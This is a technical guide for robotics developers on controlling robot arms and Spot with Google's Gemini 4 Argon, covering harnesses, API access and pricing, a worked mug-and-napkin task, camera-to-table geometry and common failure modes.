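# Gemini 4 Argon for robotics developers: zero-shot control, generated code and agentic workflows

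## What Google released and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It takes in text, images and video and produces text, including computer code. On 13 October 2026, the day the model went on general release, Google engineer Rao published *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026), which contains a set of prompts (the written instructions a user gives a model) and videos of what robots did when Argon followed them.

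Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, had announced Argon two weeks earlier as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, not robotics. Google has a separate line of models for robots, called Gemini Robotics, and Rao's post is interesting largely because it shows how much a model from outside that line can do with robots.

Rao sorts the examples into four areas, of which robot control is the most concrete. In one demonstration, Argon directs Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, to pick up soda cans and drop them into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Before Spot steps on the real pedal, Argon builds a digital twin (a simulated copy) of the bin and practises on it. In another, Argon directs a simple robotic arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. In a demonstration without a physical robot, Argon writes instructions for Gemini Omni,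 a video world model, which generates video of what would happen after a described action. Over 33 steps, the robot hands in the video push five Scrabble tiles into a row that spells ARGON.

The area Rao calls Real2Sim involves building simulations of real scenes from a robot's camera feed, first-person video or a sketch on paper. "Physical understanding" is mostly work on recordings. It includes hindsight labelling, which means describing and scoring a robot recording after the event so that it can be used for training, and value functions, which give a numerical score for how close the robot is to success at each moment of a task. Under "research and self-improvement", Argon refines a robot's actions in simulation or over repeated runs on the hardware.

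These are worked examples, not a study. Rao gives the prompt and video for the three robot-control demonstrations, but not the number of attempts or failures. The 87% score at the top of the post is from ERQA, a test that uses multiple-choice questions about images and involves no robot.

### How a robot is operated

A robot arm is a chain of rigid pieces with a motor at each joint. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. Spot has twelve in its legs and six in its arm. An arm usually needs at least six to reach any point within range at any angle, because three numbers fix a position and three more fix an orientation. At the end of the arm is a gripper, often just two parallel fingers that open and close. Hands can be far more complicated. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of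 freedom on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik.

Such a machine operates in a cycle. Sensors first measure its current state, with cameras capturing the scene and encoders in the joints measuring each joint's angle. A policy, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action, then chooses what to do. Usually it chooses a goal, which a controller then turns into motion. For instance, one sample command in Rao's mug prompt sends the gripper to a point 28 cm out from the robot's base, 5 cm to the left and 4 cm above the table. The controller, a fast and quite conventional program, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there and adjusts the motors many times a second until the joints reach those angles, after which the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats.

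If the policy takes in that new report before choosing the next action, the robot is working in a closed loop. The alternative is to fix the whole sequence in advance, which is simpler and faster, but if the mug slips out of the gripper at the second step, the arm will carry out the remaining steps without it.

A model that outputs text can't move a motor, so developers need a harness, software that feeds the model observations, offers it commands and executes the ones it chooses. The commands are action primitives, ready-made robot movements such as grasp or place that the model calls with numbers. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes one example. The company's engineers wrote a small script for each command to translate the model's output into calls to Spot's API (application programming interface, the set of commands that one program offers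 to another). They allowed only five actions: going from place to place, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. Descriptions as short as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected, so they had to add context as they refined each script.

### Three kinds of model

Google now has three kinds of model that can be used in this cycle, and news reports tend to call all of them "Gemini". They differ mainly in what they output.

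| Kind of model | What it outputs | What still has to turn that into motion | Google's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Text and code, including calls to robot commands | A harness with action primitives, and the robot's controller | Gemini 2.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Embodied reasoning model | Plans, points and boxes on an image, calls to tools | The same, or a VLA that it calls as a tool | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
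| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Motor commands | The robot's own controller | Gemini Robotics, Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 |

A general model such as Argon operates a robot much as it operates software. It reads a description of the current state, usually with a picture, and writes a command.

An embodied reasoning model interprets scenes and plans physical tasks but leaves the motor commands to other software. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) defines embodied reasoning as the ability to tie objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use the result in robotics. Examples include pointing to the handle of a spoon, drawing a box around a spill, and predicting where and at what angle a gripper should close. The team's first such model, Gemini Robotics-ER, was a version of the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash with these abilities strengthened.

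A VLA turns images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Unlike the other two kinds of model, it has to learn from recordings of robots in action, but it can produce quick, continuous movement. Parada's examples for Gemini Robotics 2 include tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag, which seem impractical to do by sending a written command for each finger.

Google often runs an embodied reasoning model and a VLA together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes an embodied reasoning model that watches a video stream, plans the steps of a task and hands the movement to whichever VLA the developer has declared as a tool. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an Apollo 2 in a trial on working car production lines picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them.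 Here too, the embodied reasoning model tracked the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

General models and embodied reasoning models differ only slightly. Both output text and can call commands. In the mug demonstration, Argon plans the task and picks the coordinates, which is embodied reasoning by the team's definition. The main difference is that Google has tuned its embodied reasoning models for robots, partly for speed. VLAs are much more distinct, because only they can work without a set of written commands.

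### What "zero-shot" means

Accounts of robot demonstrations use the term "zero-shot" for three different claims:

- the model received no demonstrations of the task;
- nobody changed the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, in order to do it;
- the robot succeeded at the first attempt.

A robot can satisfy one of these without satisfying another. Graesser and Xia (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, show a two-armed ALOHA robot packing boxes and folding a dress. For each task, they put ten demonstrations into the model's context, the material it reads before it answers, and left its weights unchanged. The Gemini Robotics Team call this few-shot control and reserve "zero-shot" for control through generated code, though neither requires fine-tuning on robot data.

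Success at the first attempt is a separate matter, and Google's cornhole demonstration does not show it. Argon taught an Apollo 2 to play the game, in which players throw small bags at a sloping board with a hole in it. 何 (2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, describes how Argon tracked a person's arm in a video of the game and mapped the movement onto the robot's joints. It measured the board's position through the robot's cameras, built a physics simulation and practised there. On the real robot, it watched where each bag landed and shifted the release point by a few centimetres. The seven hits in a row that Google reported came after those corrections, and Antipov (2026), in *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*, points out that Google has not published how many throws came before the hits. It is also doubtful that the result was demonstration-free, since the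 video showed a human doing the same task.

From here on, zero-shot control means operating a robot on a task without demonstrations of that task and without changing the model's weights. How many tries the robot needs is a separate question of reliability.

Under this definition, a task can fairly be called zero-shot even if the developer has worked out much of it in the prompt. When Graesser and Xia asked Gemini 2.5 to put a banana in a bowl, "zero-shot, with no additional training", their prompt contained sample code that located the banana, moved to a point 10 cm above it, lowered the gripper and closed the fingers. The model had to work out the other half of the task.

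### Robot control through generated code before Argon

The idea of having a language model write a robot's program goes back to 2022, when Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google published *Code as Policies*. They gave a language model a few examples, each pairing an instruction with the Python code that carries it out, followed by a new instruction. The model then wrote code that called the robot's existing functions for seeing and moving. This code, the "policy" of the title, could include loops and conditions. The language model could not process images, so separate vision software had to supply the objects' positions. Rao's mug prompt still lists its commands under the heading "Code-as-Policies Primitives".

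Models that accept images took over part of the perception work. In March 2025 the Gemini Robotics Team presented zero-shot control through generated code as one use of Gemini 2.0 and its embodied reasoning variant. Graesser and Xia followed in June with Gemini 2.5, which, like Argon, is a general model. Their prompt for putting a banana in a bowl listed six commands, and Gemini 2.5 produced two workable plans from them. In one, the arm carries the banana to the bowl and drops it in. In the other, the model inferred that the right arm could not reach the bowl, so its code had the left arm bring the bowl to the banana. One of the six commands returned a gripper position and angle from Gemini Robotics-ER or another grasping routine, so the model did not have to find the grasp itself.

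In September 2025, Google made an embodied reasoning model available to all developers for the first time. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes what is recognisably zero-shot control, though it doesn't use the term. The model breaks a request such as "clean up the table" into steps and calls the robot's hardware API, a grasping model or a vision-language-action (VLA) model for each one. By July 2026, Hansen and Xu had used its successor to send the robot Spot to fetch a snack, using Spot's own commands for navigation and arm movement.

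Google had therefore offered zero-shot control through a robot API for about sixteen months when Rao's post came out, and neither using a general model nor using Spot was new. The most visible advance is finer control of the arm. Argon itself chooses the position, height and angle of a grasp from a wrist-camera picture, over which the harness has drawn a 2 cm grid, and it gets an updated picture after every turn. The smallest movements in the sample commands are a few millimetres, and the gripper can also descend until it touches something. The June 2025 prompt had nothing comparable. The model had to write a program, and the only feedback built into the commands was an object's detected position.

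The other clear addition is practice. The model builds a simulation of what is in front of the robot and rehearses in it, and it also steers a video world model. Neither capability appears in the two 2025 posts.

The labelling work has more precedent. Byrne and Xia had already shown ER 1.5 producing timestamped steps from a video of two robotic arms sorting pens, and they listed progress estimation among its strengths. Hansen and Xu's model sorted video frames into five bands of progress. Rao goes further by proposing dense value functions, which score each moment instead of assigning it to a broad band, and by using the same general model that controls the robot and writes the simulation.

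The prompts depend on a lot of existing software. The mug and napkin prompt sends commands to a server already running on the same computer as the model's tools. The server draws the grid, checks whether the gripper is holding anything and moves the arm. The Spot prompt uses a "spot-mobile-manipulation skill" but doesn't describe what it contains. A developer with a different robot can copy Rao's wording, but will have to provide equivalents of the server and the skill before Argon can move anything.

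## Getting access to Argon and what it costs

Developers can access Argon through two paid APIs, and subscribers can use it in some of Google's apps. None of these options includes the software that connects Argon to a robot.

The most direct way to use Argon is through the Gemini API. Google's changelog lists the model's identifier as `gemini-4-argon`. A developer creates a key in AI Studio, Google's web console for trying out models, then writes a program that sends text and images and gets text back. Companies can also use the model through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which many price guides still call Vertex AI.

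Either interface can run a robot loop. *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026) lists image input and tool calls among Argon's features. In a tool call, the model outputs a command's name and values in a fixed format that the harness can easily read.

何 reports that Google AI Ultra subscribers can also use Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, where AI agents write and run programs. Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) adds that cheaper subscriptions don't include it. Antigravity may suit Rao's mug prompt better than the bare API does. The prompt tells Argon to send commands with `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. An agent that can run shell commands on the computer attached to the robot could follow the prompt as written. With the bare API, the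 developer has to write the program that runs each command. The API also offers agents that run on a Google-hosted machine, but there 127.0.0.1 would mean Google's machine, not the robot's.

Pro and Ultra subscribers can use Argon in the Gemini app and in Google Search's AI Mode. Neither is useful for a robot control loop, because someone would have to upload each photo from the wrist camera and copy each command to the robot by hand. The app subscriptions also don't include API access, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

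### Context and rate limits

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long in English, and images count as tokens too. Argon can handle 1,048,576 tokens at once, counting the input, its reasoning and the visible answer together (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). A short manipulation task will use far fewer.

Rate limits matter more. Google's rate-limit page sets them by requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day, and applies them to a whole project, so creating more keys doesn't help. The figures for each model appear only in the developer's own AI Studio account. The page does give spending limits by tier, and as of July 2026, before Argon came out, they were:

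| Tier | How to qualify | Spending limit in any ten minutes | Billing cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link an active billing account | $10 | $250 |
| 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days after the first payment | $200 | $2,000 |
| 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days after the first payment | $200 | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

One arm doing one task at a time should stay under the limit of $10 in ten minutes, but a developer who labels hundreds of recordings in parallel may exceed it. Requests over the limit return an error, so the harness needs a rule for what the arm does if it is holding something when a request fails.

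Speed and uptime are also practical constraints. In mid-October, ModelIndex found that Argon took 2.2 seconds to produce its first token on the enterprise platform, then generated about 105 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token reply takes about seven seconds, and ten in a row take over a minute, not counting the robot's movements. ModelIndex also recorded uptime of 99.4% on the enterprise platform but only 82.6% through AI Studio. These figures date from two days after the release, when demand was probably unusual, so current figures would be a better basis for choosing between the two.

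### Prices

Argon costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with 95% off cached input, which is text or images the model has recently processed in an earlier request. These rates are double the launch prices, which ended on 30 November 2026. Press reports at launch gave $2 for input and $10 for output, with the same discount on cached input, and Google Cloud's price list confirms those figures.

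| Price per million tokens | To 30 November 2026 | From 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input (text, images, video or audio) | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Batch or flex: input / output | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 |
| Priority: input / output | $3.60 / $18.00 | $7.20 / $36.00 |

These rates apply to the platform's global endpoint, where Google chooses the region that handles the request. Regional endpoints cost 10% more. The price per token does not depend on prompt length.

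Batch processing returns results later, so it suits labelling recordings but not controlling a moving arm. Priority processing is meant for urgent requests, but its default rate limits are only 0.3 times the standard ones.

Argon has no free tier. According to Puter, Google therefore doesn't use the content of requests to improve its products, although it does use free-tier content this way. This matters for a robot whose cameras film a home or workplace.

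Since the increase, Argon has cost more than two other Gemini 4 models on the same list, Neon ($3 for input and $15 for output) and Hydrogen ($1.50 and $7.50). Rao's demonstrations used Argon, so a developer who wants to save money with Neon or Hydrogen would have to test whether the cheaper model is good enough on the robot.

### What a run costs

Suppose a robot task takes ten turns, each with one request and one command. The API bills for everything in a request, and the input grows each turn because the harness normally sends the whole history, so that the model has a record of earlier attempts. If the instructions take 4,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000 for a picture, a status report and the previous command, the input at turn *k* is 4,000 + 2,000*k* tokens. That is 6,000 tokens at the first turn and 24,000 at the tenth.

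Over ten turns, this comes to 150,000 input tokens. If Argon writes 500 tokens a turn, the output is 5,000 tokens. The run cost $0.35 at the launch price ($0.30 for input and $0.05 for output) and now costs $0.70.

These token counts are assumptions, and three things can change the bill a lot:

| Ten-turn run | Launch price | Price from 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.35 | $0.70 |
| With 2,000 reasoning tokens a turn | $0.55 | $1.10 |
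| With a second camera picture of 1,120 tokens a turn | $0.47 | $0.95 |
| With the best possible caching | $0.11 | $0.22 |
| With the best possible caching and 2,000 reasoning tokens a turn | $0.31 | $0.62 |

**Reasoning.** Google bills the model's hidden reasoning as output, at five times the input rate. Rao's prompt limits Argon to a one-sentence observation and a command, but the model can still use thousands of reasoning tokens before a short answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* reports that Argon produced 110 million output tokens on the firm's tests, against a median of 82 million for comparable models. For simple tasks, Puter recommends lowering the thinking level, a setting for how much a model reasons. This is risky for a robot, because one failed grasp can add turns that use more tokens than the setting saves.

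**Images.** Argon charges the same input rate for images as for text, so an image's cost depends on its token count. Google Cloud's price list gives 258 tokens per image for one earlier Gemini model and 1,120 for another. At the higher figure, a second camera adds 61,600 input tokens over ten turns, because the harness sends the first picture ten times, the second nine times and so on. At the lower figure, it would add only about six cents to the current bill.

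**Caching.** In the best case, everything the harness has sent before counts as cached. Only 24,000 of the 150,000 input tokens are new, and the other 126,000 cost about two and a half cents at current prices. Argon's caching is automatic and has no storage fee, but not every request is guaranteed to benefit. The discount also depends on the start of the request staying the same. A harness that puts the current time at the top, or deletes old pictures to save tokens, loses the discount on everything after the change. It is better to put the fixed instructions first and add new material at the end.

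The number of turns matters even more without caching. Rao's prompt gives Argon three levels of detail to choose from, ranging from a coarse plan of two to four calls to fine adjustment with eight to twenty. On the assumptions above, a four-turn run now costs $0.18 and a twenty-turn run costs $2.20, twelve times as much for five times as many turns. The best possible caching cuts the cost of the twenty-turn run to $0.47.

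A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If the robot succeeds half the time, the $0.70 run costs $1.40 per success, not counting the robot or the person who resets the table. Google doesn't usually charge for requests that return an error, but since 13 November it has charged for answers of more than 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out.

### Who can use which model

Argon is easier to get than Google's models built for robots. Of those, only the embodied reasoning model is open to all developers.

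| Model | Who can use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Paying API developers, enterprise platform customers and some app subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying API developers since 10 November, and enterprise platform customers |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Enterprise platform customers, at the prices above |
| Gemini Omni Flash (video generation) | API developers |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (embodied reasoning) | API developers, as a public preview; private preview on the enterprise platform |
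| Gemini Robotics 2 (VLA) | Early-access partners; others can join a waitlist |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (a VLA that runs on the robot) | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (VLA) | Announced on 10 November; general access not confirmed |

Google DeepMind (2026) set the early-access terms for Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 in July. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the newest VLA in November. Developers outside the partner programme should confirm with Google that they can get 2.5 before planning around it.

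ER 2 is the obvious alternative to Argon for a developer who can't get a VLA. It comes in two versions, `gemini-robotics-er-2-preview` and a streaming one for live video and audio. But it is a preview, and Google withdraws previews quickly. According to Google's changelog, ER 1.5 shut down on 30 April 2026, sixteen days after the announcement, and its replacement, ER 1.6, was due to shut down on 31 August. Anyone who had built a robot on ER 1.5 had to change models twice in about four months.

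Argon should remain available longer. Google Cloud's model comparison gives a retirement date of "October 13, 2027 or later" for its newest entry, exactly a year after Argon's release.

### What the developer has to supply

API access doesn't include the arm server, the grid-drawing tool or the Spot skill that Rao's prompts rely on. Rao prints the prompts but doesn't link to downloads for these tools, and Google doesn't appear to have released them elsewhere.

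For the arm, the developer first needs a server that accepts the commands in the prompt and turns them into joint movements. Some commands are simple, such as opening the gripper. Others require the server to detect contact with the table or a failed grasp. The server also has to report the gripper's position, whether it is holding anything and the limits of the workspace.

Annotating the picture requires careful calibration. To draw a 2 cm grid over the table, the software needs the camera's position on the wrist, the distortion of its lens and the arm's current position, and it must redo the calculation whenever the wrist moves. If the calibration is a centimetre out, Argon can read the grid correctly and still send the gripper a centimetre to the side of the mug.

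Spot needs a different set of tools, like the scripts that Boston Dynamics wrote for Gemini Robotics. The five actions in those scripts would not be enough for the bin demonstration, since Spot must place one front foot on a pedal while balancing on the other three. The prompt also specifies two checking agents, one for the foot and one for the hand, which the developer's agent software must be able to run.

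Google has published code that developers could start from. Hansen and Xu released the program behind their snack-fetching Spot, along with other examples for ER 2. According to Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model should sit above the robot's controllers and not replace them. The samples follow that design, with an agent server that receives the model's tool calls and passes them to a separate adapter for each robot. A developer could probably keep the adapters and replace ER 2 with Argon, but would need to change the streaming parts. A cheaper way to start is Google's *robotics pointing sample*, a single script that connects a USB camera and Gemini to an SO-101, a small hobbyist arm.

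Agentpedia also advises against giving the model a general shell or an unrestricted web client. It recommends a short list of narrow commands, such as "pick if clear" and "stop", each of which checks its own limits before anything moves. Rao's mug prompt comes close to what Agentpedia warns against, since Argon runs its own `curl` commands. That is convenient for a demonstration on one computer, but in a harness built for regular use, it would be safer to declare each robot command as a tool and let the developer's program send the request, so that Argon cannot run anything else.

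## Controlling a robot arm with no task training

A developer with access to Argon and a running arm server can try the mug-and-napkin task, in which the arm has to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside. It is the easiest of Google's control demonstrations to copy because Rao prints the whole prompt with a sample of every command. Google published a video of the task but no success rate.

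### One run of the task

Argon starts with two files. `wrist_cam.png` is a picture from the wrist camera, and `obs.json` describes the arm's state in text, including the gripper's position, whether it is holding anything and whether the last command worked.

The harness has already marked up the picture:

- A grid with 2 cm spacing covers the table, and yellow numbers give positions in centimetres. Up in the picture means away from the robot's base.
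- A cyan crosshair shows where the gripper's fingers would meet.
- Cyan brackets show how far apart the fingers are and the line along which they close.
- A green line follows the long axis of the object, so that Argon can match the gripper's angle to it.

The green line helps Argon more than it appears to, because some software must find the object and measure its direction to draw the line before Argon sees the picture. Rao doesn't describe that software.

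The post also doesn't list the commands that Argon sent, but the prompt describes the routine in enough detail to reconstruct a likely run. On the first turn, Argon picks a level of detail, writes a short plan and a one-sentence observation, and sends a command to the local server, normally `look_at`, which puts the camera over a chosen spot. The sample values are for a spot 35 cm out from the base and 13 cm to the left, seen from a height of 14 cm. The server moves the arm, takes a new picture and draws a fresh grid on it.

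Argon then reads the mug's position from the yellow numbers and sends `grasp` with a position, a height and an angle. The grid is in centimetres but the commands are in metres, so Argon has to convert a reading of 24 to 0.24. After the grasp, the status report should show that the gripper is holding something, and the new picture should show the mug between its fingers. If the server returns `grasp_failed`, Argon should follow the prompt's instruction to look again and recover.

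To stand the mug up, Argon has to turn it about 90 degrees. If the fingers hold the mug across its width from above, tilting the gripper towards the horizontal turns the mug upright. Argon can do this because the prompt lets it set the gripper's tilt, roll and compass direction as well as its position. Argon then lowers the mug until the base touches the table, lets go and checks the next picture.

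The napkin needs the same steps without the rotation. Two of the sample commands use the same location, 24 cm out and 6 cm to the left. One lowers an object towards a height of 1.5 cm until it touches something, and the other places an object at 7.5 cm. These would suit setting the mug down and then dropping the napkin into it from about rim height.

Finally, Argon sends `done`. Before accepting that, it is worth taking a picture with the gripper open and out of the way. In *Robo-Harness K1*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 139 successes by Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on a simulated arm. They then opened the gripper while the arm stayed still, and 11 of the 139 tasks were no longer complete.

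### What the commands do

| Purpose | Command | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Look | `look_at` | Points the wrist camera at a spot and sets the height of the grid |
| Locate | `deproject` | Converts a point in the picture into a position at a given height |
| Grasp | `grasp` | Moves to a position at a given angle and closes the fingers |
| Place | `place` | Carries the object to a position and lets go |
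| Move to a pose | `goto` | Moves the gripper to an exact position and angle |
| Take a small step | `move_by` | Shifts or tilts the gripper slightly from where it is |
| Move until contact | `move_until_contact`, `place_until_contact` | Lowers the gripper until something stops it |

Four more commands open the gripper, close it, send the arm to its home position and end the run.

Argon can apparently put several commands in one request, because one sample line stores the result of `deproject` as `x` and `y` and the next passes them to `grasp`. The sample speeds fall as the work gets finer, from 0.10 for `goto` to 0.04 for `move_by` and 0.03 for `move_until_contact`, presumably in metres per second.

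The arm seems to detect contact without a touch sensor. As it descends, the controller keeps lowering the commanded position, and the gripper normally follows close behind. When the fingers or the object they hold meet the table, the gripper stops but the commanded position keeps going down, so the gap between the two grows. The setting `max_lag=0.012` appears to count a 12 mm gap as contact. At 3 cm per second, a stopped gripper reaches that gap in 0.4 seconds. The setting `relief=0.002` probably backs the arm off by 2 mm. Without it, the motors would keep pressing down, since they push harder as the gap widens.

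These values need tuning for each arm. Any arm lags a little in free air, and more at high speed or with a heavy load, so a threshold that is too low can stop it before it touches anything. A threshold that is too high lets the arm press hard enough to damage the mug. A crumpled napkin may be too soft to hold the gripper back, so a fixed height is safer for it.

Reporting lag is also useful after ordinary movements. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trying to move a bowl to a plate using only camera images. The gripper stayed at almost the same height despite commands to go lower. Astra noted the problem but ended the attempt after 13 calls without solving it.

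### How often to look

Rao's prompt asks Argon to choose one of three levels of detail at the start:

| Level | Calls | Typical sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2–4 | Look, grasp, place, finish |
| Hover and verify | 4–7 | Look, hover at 4 cm, check that the brackets straddle the object, grasp, lower until contact, finish |
| Fine visual correction | 8–20 | Look, grasp, move close to the goal, then correct in small steps with a new picture after each |

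The coarse level is worth using when a centimetre of error makes no difference and a failed grasp leaves the object where it was. The napkin is a good candidate. Hovering helps when the fingers have little clearance or a bad approach would knock the object over.

Fine correction is for jobs where the object's angle matters or the last centimetre involves contact, such as standing the mug up. Li and colleagues found these jobs much harder than simpler ones, even with good measurements. Using a simulated Panda arm, Gemini 3.7 Flash lifted, stacked and restacked cubes in all 60 attempts but fitted a nut over a peg in only 12 of 20.

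The level that uses the fewest calls per attempt doesn't always use the fewest per success. Suppose a coarse run takes four calls and works half the time, while hovering takes seven calls and works 90% of the time. If each failure means starting again, both need about eight calls per success (4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 and 7 ÷ 0.9 = 7.8). Hovering is then better because it drops fewer mugs and someone has to reset the table less often. Time matters too, since the replies alone in a twenty-call run take well over two minutes.

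The prompt makes Argon choose between fine correction and a coarse run once for the whole task. A developer could save calls by splitting the task in two, with fine correction for the mug and a coarse run for the napkin.

Checking the brackets from a low height reduces parallax error. The crosshair marks a point in the air between the fingers, and the camera sees that point from one side. Suppose the camera looks straight down from 6 cm to the side of the fingers and 12 cm above their tips. When the tips are 12 cm above an object, the crosshair covers a spot 6 cm from where the fingers would land. When they are 2.5 cm above it, the difference between the sample heights for hovering and grasping, the error is 1.25 cm. A server could avoid this error by drawing the crosshair on the table directly below the fingers.

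Another way to check is to show the model the planned position before the arm moves. *VIA* (Hu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an on-screen control panel where it places a virtual gripper, takes a screenshot and adjusts the gripper's position. The panel can draw the virtual gripper as an outline over the camera picture. This adds model calls, but the model can correct mistakes before the arm touches anything.

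### From a pixel to a position on the table

A single picture shows an object's direction but not its distance. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developer guide for its embodied reasoning models, has an example that returns 2D coordinates and suggests passing them directly to a robotics API, which must then supply the distance. Byrne and Xia recommend getting it from the robot's 3D sensors. The mug harness uses a known height instead.

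Each pixel corresponds to a ray, a straight line running out from the camera. Anything on that line would appear at the same pixel. If the object sits on a surface of known height, it must be where the ray crosses that surface.

The calculation is simplest for a camera that looks straight down. Call its height above the surface *h*, the pixel's distance from the centre of the picture *p*, and the camera's focal length in pixels *f*. The triangle inside the camera has the same shape as the one between the camera and the table, so the object's distance *d* from the point directly below the camera is:

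*d* = *h* × *p* / *f*

In the sample `look_at` command, the height is 14 cm and the grid is at 1.5 cm. If 14 cm is the height of the camera, *h* is 14 − 1.5 = 12.5 cm. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 60 pixels off centre is offset by 12.5 × 60 / 600 = 1.25 cm, and a point 300 pixels off centre by 6.25 cm. The server adds this offset to the camera's position to get coordinates the arm can use.

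By the same formula, an error of 3 cm in the assumed height shifts the position by 3 × 300 / 600 = 1.5 cm at 300 pixels off centre, but only 0.3 cm at 60 pixels. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of an object 5 cm wide, so the larger error could bring a finger down on top of the object.

The fallen mug is a hard case because its top is well above the grid. If the mug is 8 cm across and the grid is drawn at a height of 1.5 cm, the gap is 6.5 cm, and a point on top of the mug that is 300 pixels off centre will appear on the grid 3.25 cm too far from the centre. The developer can use `look_at` to set the grid to the height of the part the gripper will hold, or to move the camera until that part is near the centre of the picture, where the camera's line of sight is almost vertical and height hardly affects the reading.

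A tilted camera needs one more step. The server converts the pixel into a direction, then uses the wrist's current angle to express it in the robot's coordinates as (*a*, *b*, *c*). If the camera is at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) and the surface is at height *s*, the ray meets it after a multiple *t* of that direction:

*t* = (*s* − *Z*) / *c*

The object is then at *X* + *ta*, *Y* + *tb*. When the ray is close to horizontal, *c* is close to zero and a tiny error in the angle shifts the result a long way, so steep views are much more reliable. A closer camera also reduces the error. If the camera points straight down, a one-degree error shifts the estimate by about 2 mm from 12.5 cm away and by almost 9 mm from 50 cm.

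Coordinate formats are easy to mix up. The values in `deproject(u=0.52, v=0.48)` look like fractions of the picture's width and height, horizontal first. In their Gemini 2.5 prompt, Graesser and Xia asked for points with the vertical value first, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so the same point would be [480, 520]. Code that swaps the two values may appear to work near the centre of the picture, where they are similar, but miss badly near a corner, so it is best to test with an object off to one side.

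A depth camera measures the distance at each pixel, so developers don't have to assume a height. Li and colleagues multiply the ray by the measured depth and convert the result to the robot's coordinates. Their calculation still depends on good calibration.

### What goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calibration | Grasps miss by a similar amount even near the centre of the picture | Put an object at a measured spot, compare the grid reading and recalibrate the camera |
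| Wrong height | Misses grow towards the edge of the picture | Change the grid height or look from directly above |
| Hidden object | The gripper or its load blocks the view, and the model relies on an old position | Move the arm aside and look from another angle before continuing |
| Failed grasp | The server reports `grasp_failed`, or the object is still in its old place | Look again and choose a new grasp from the new picture |
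| Slow turns | The object has moved since the last picture | Take a picture just before moving, and use fewer calls |
| False finish | Argon sends `done` while the task is incomplete | Have a person or separate software check the final picture |

Bad coordinates can be hard to spot from the model's written descriptions. In one run without depth measurements, Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to put a bowl on a plate. It named the right bowl and destination, then sent six consecutive moves at the same height, with sideways targets spread over 14 cm. It described each move as centring over the bowl. Someone reading only one-sentence observations, the format in Rao's prompt, would have seen nothing wrong. Logging the coordinates and the picture as well would help a developer spot such errors.

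Failed grasps can also go unnoticed for several moves. When Gemini was fitting the nut with a simulated UR5e arm, it closed the gripper, tried to lift the nut and moved towards the peg. A new search then found the nut near its starting position. The second attempt also failed, and the third succeeded, after 35 calls in total. A small test lift makes it less likely that a failed grasp will go unnoticed. In a successful run, Astra closed the gripper on a bowl, asked for a 25 mm lift and checked the result before carrying the bowl to the plate.

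The `holding` value in the status report is useful but may be wrong for some objects. If the server calculates it from the gap between the fingers, a napkin squeezed flat could look like an empty gripper.

Sometimes the model gets accurate feedback and still doesn't change its approach. When Astra had to put a plate on top of a drawer, the harness reported that the arm was making only 26% and then 10% of the commanded movement. Astra kept making small corrections until it ran out of steps, after 97 calls. The plate was still 6.7 cm out of position near the end. A harness could prevent this with a rule, such as requiring a new grasp after three corrections that barely move the object.

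Even marks drawn on the camera image can mislead a model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) drew a crosshair in the centre of a robot dog's camera view. Claude Opus 4.6 used it to straighten the robot's path along a hallway, as intended, but also treated a trash can to the left of the crosshair as out of the way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

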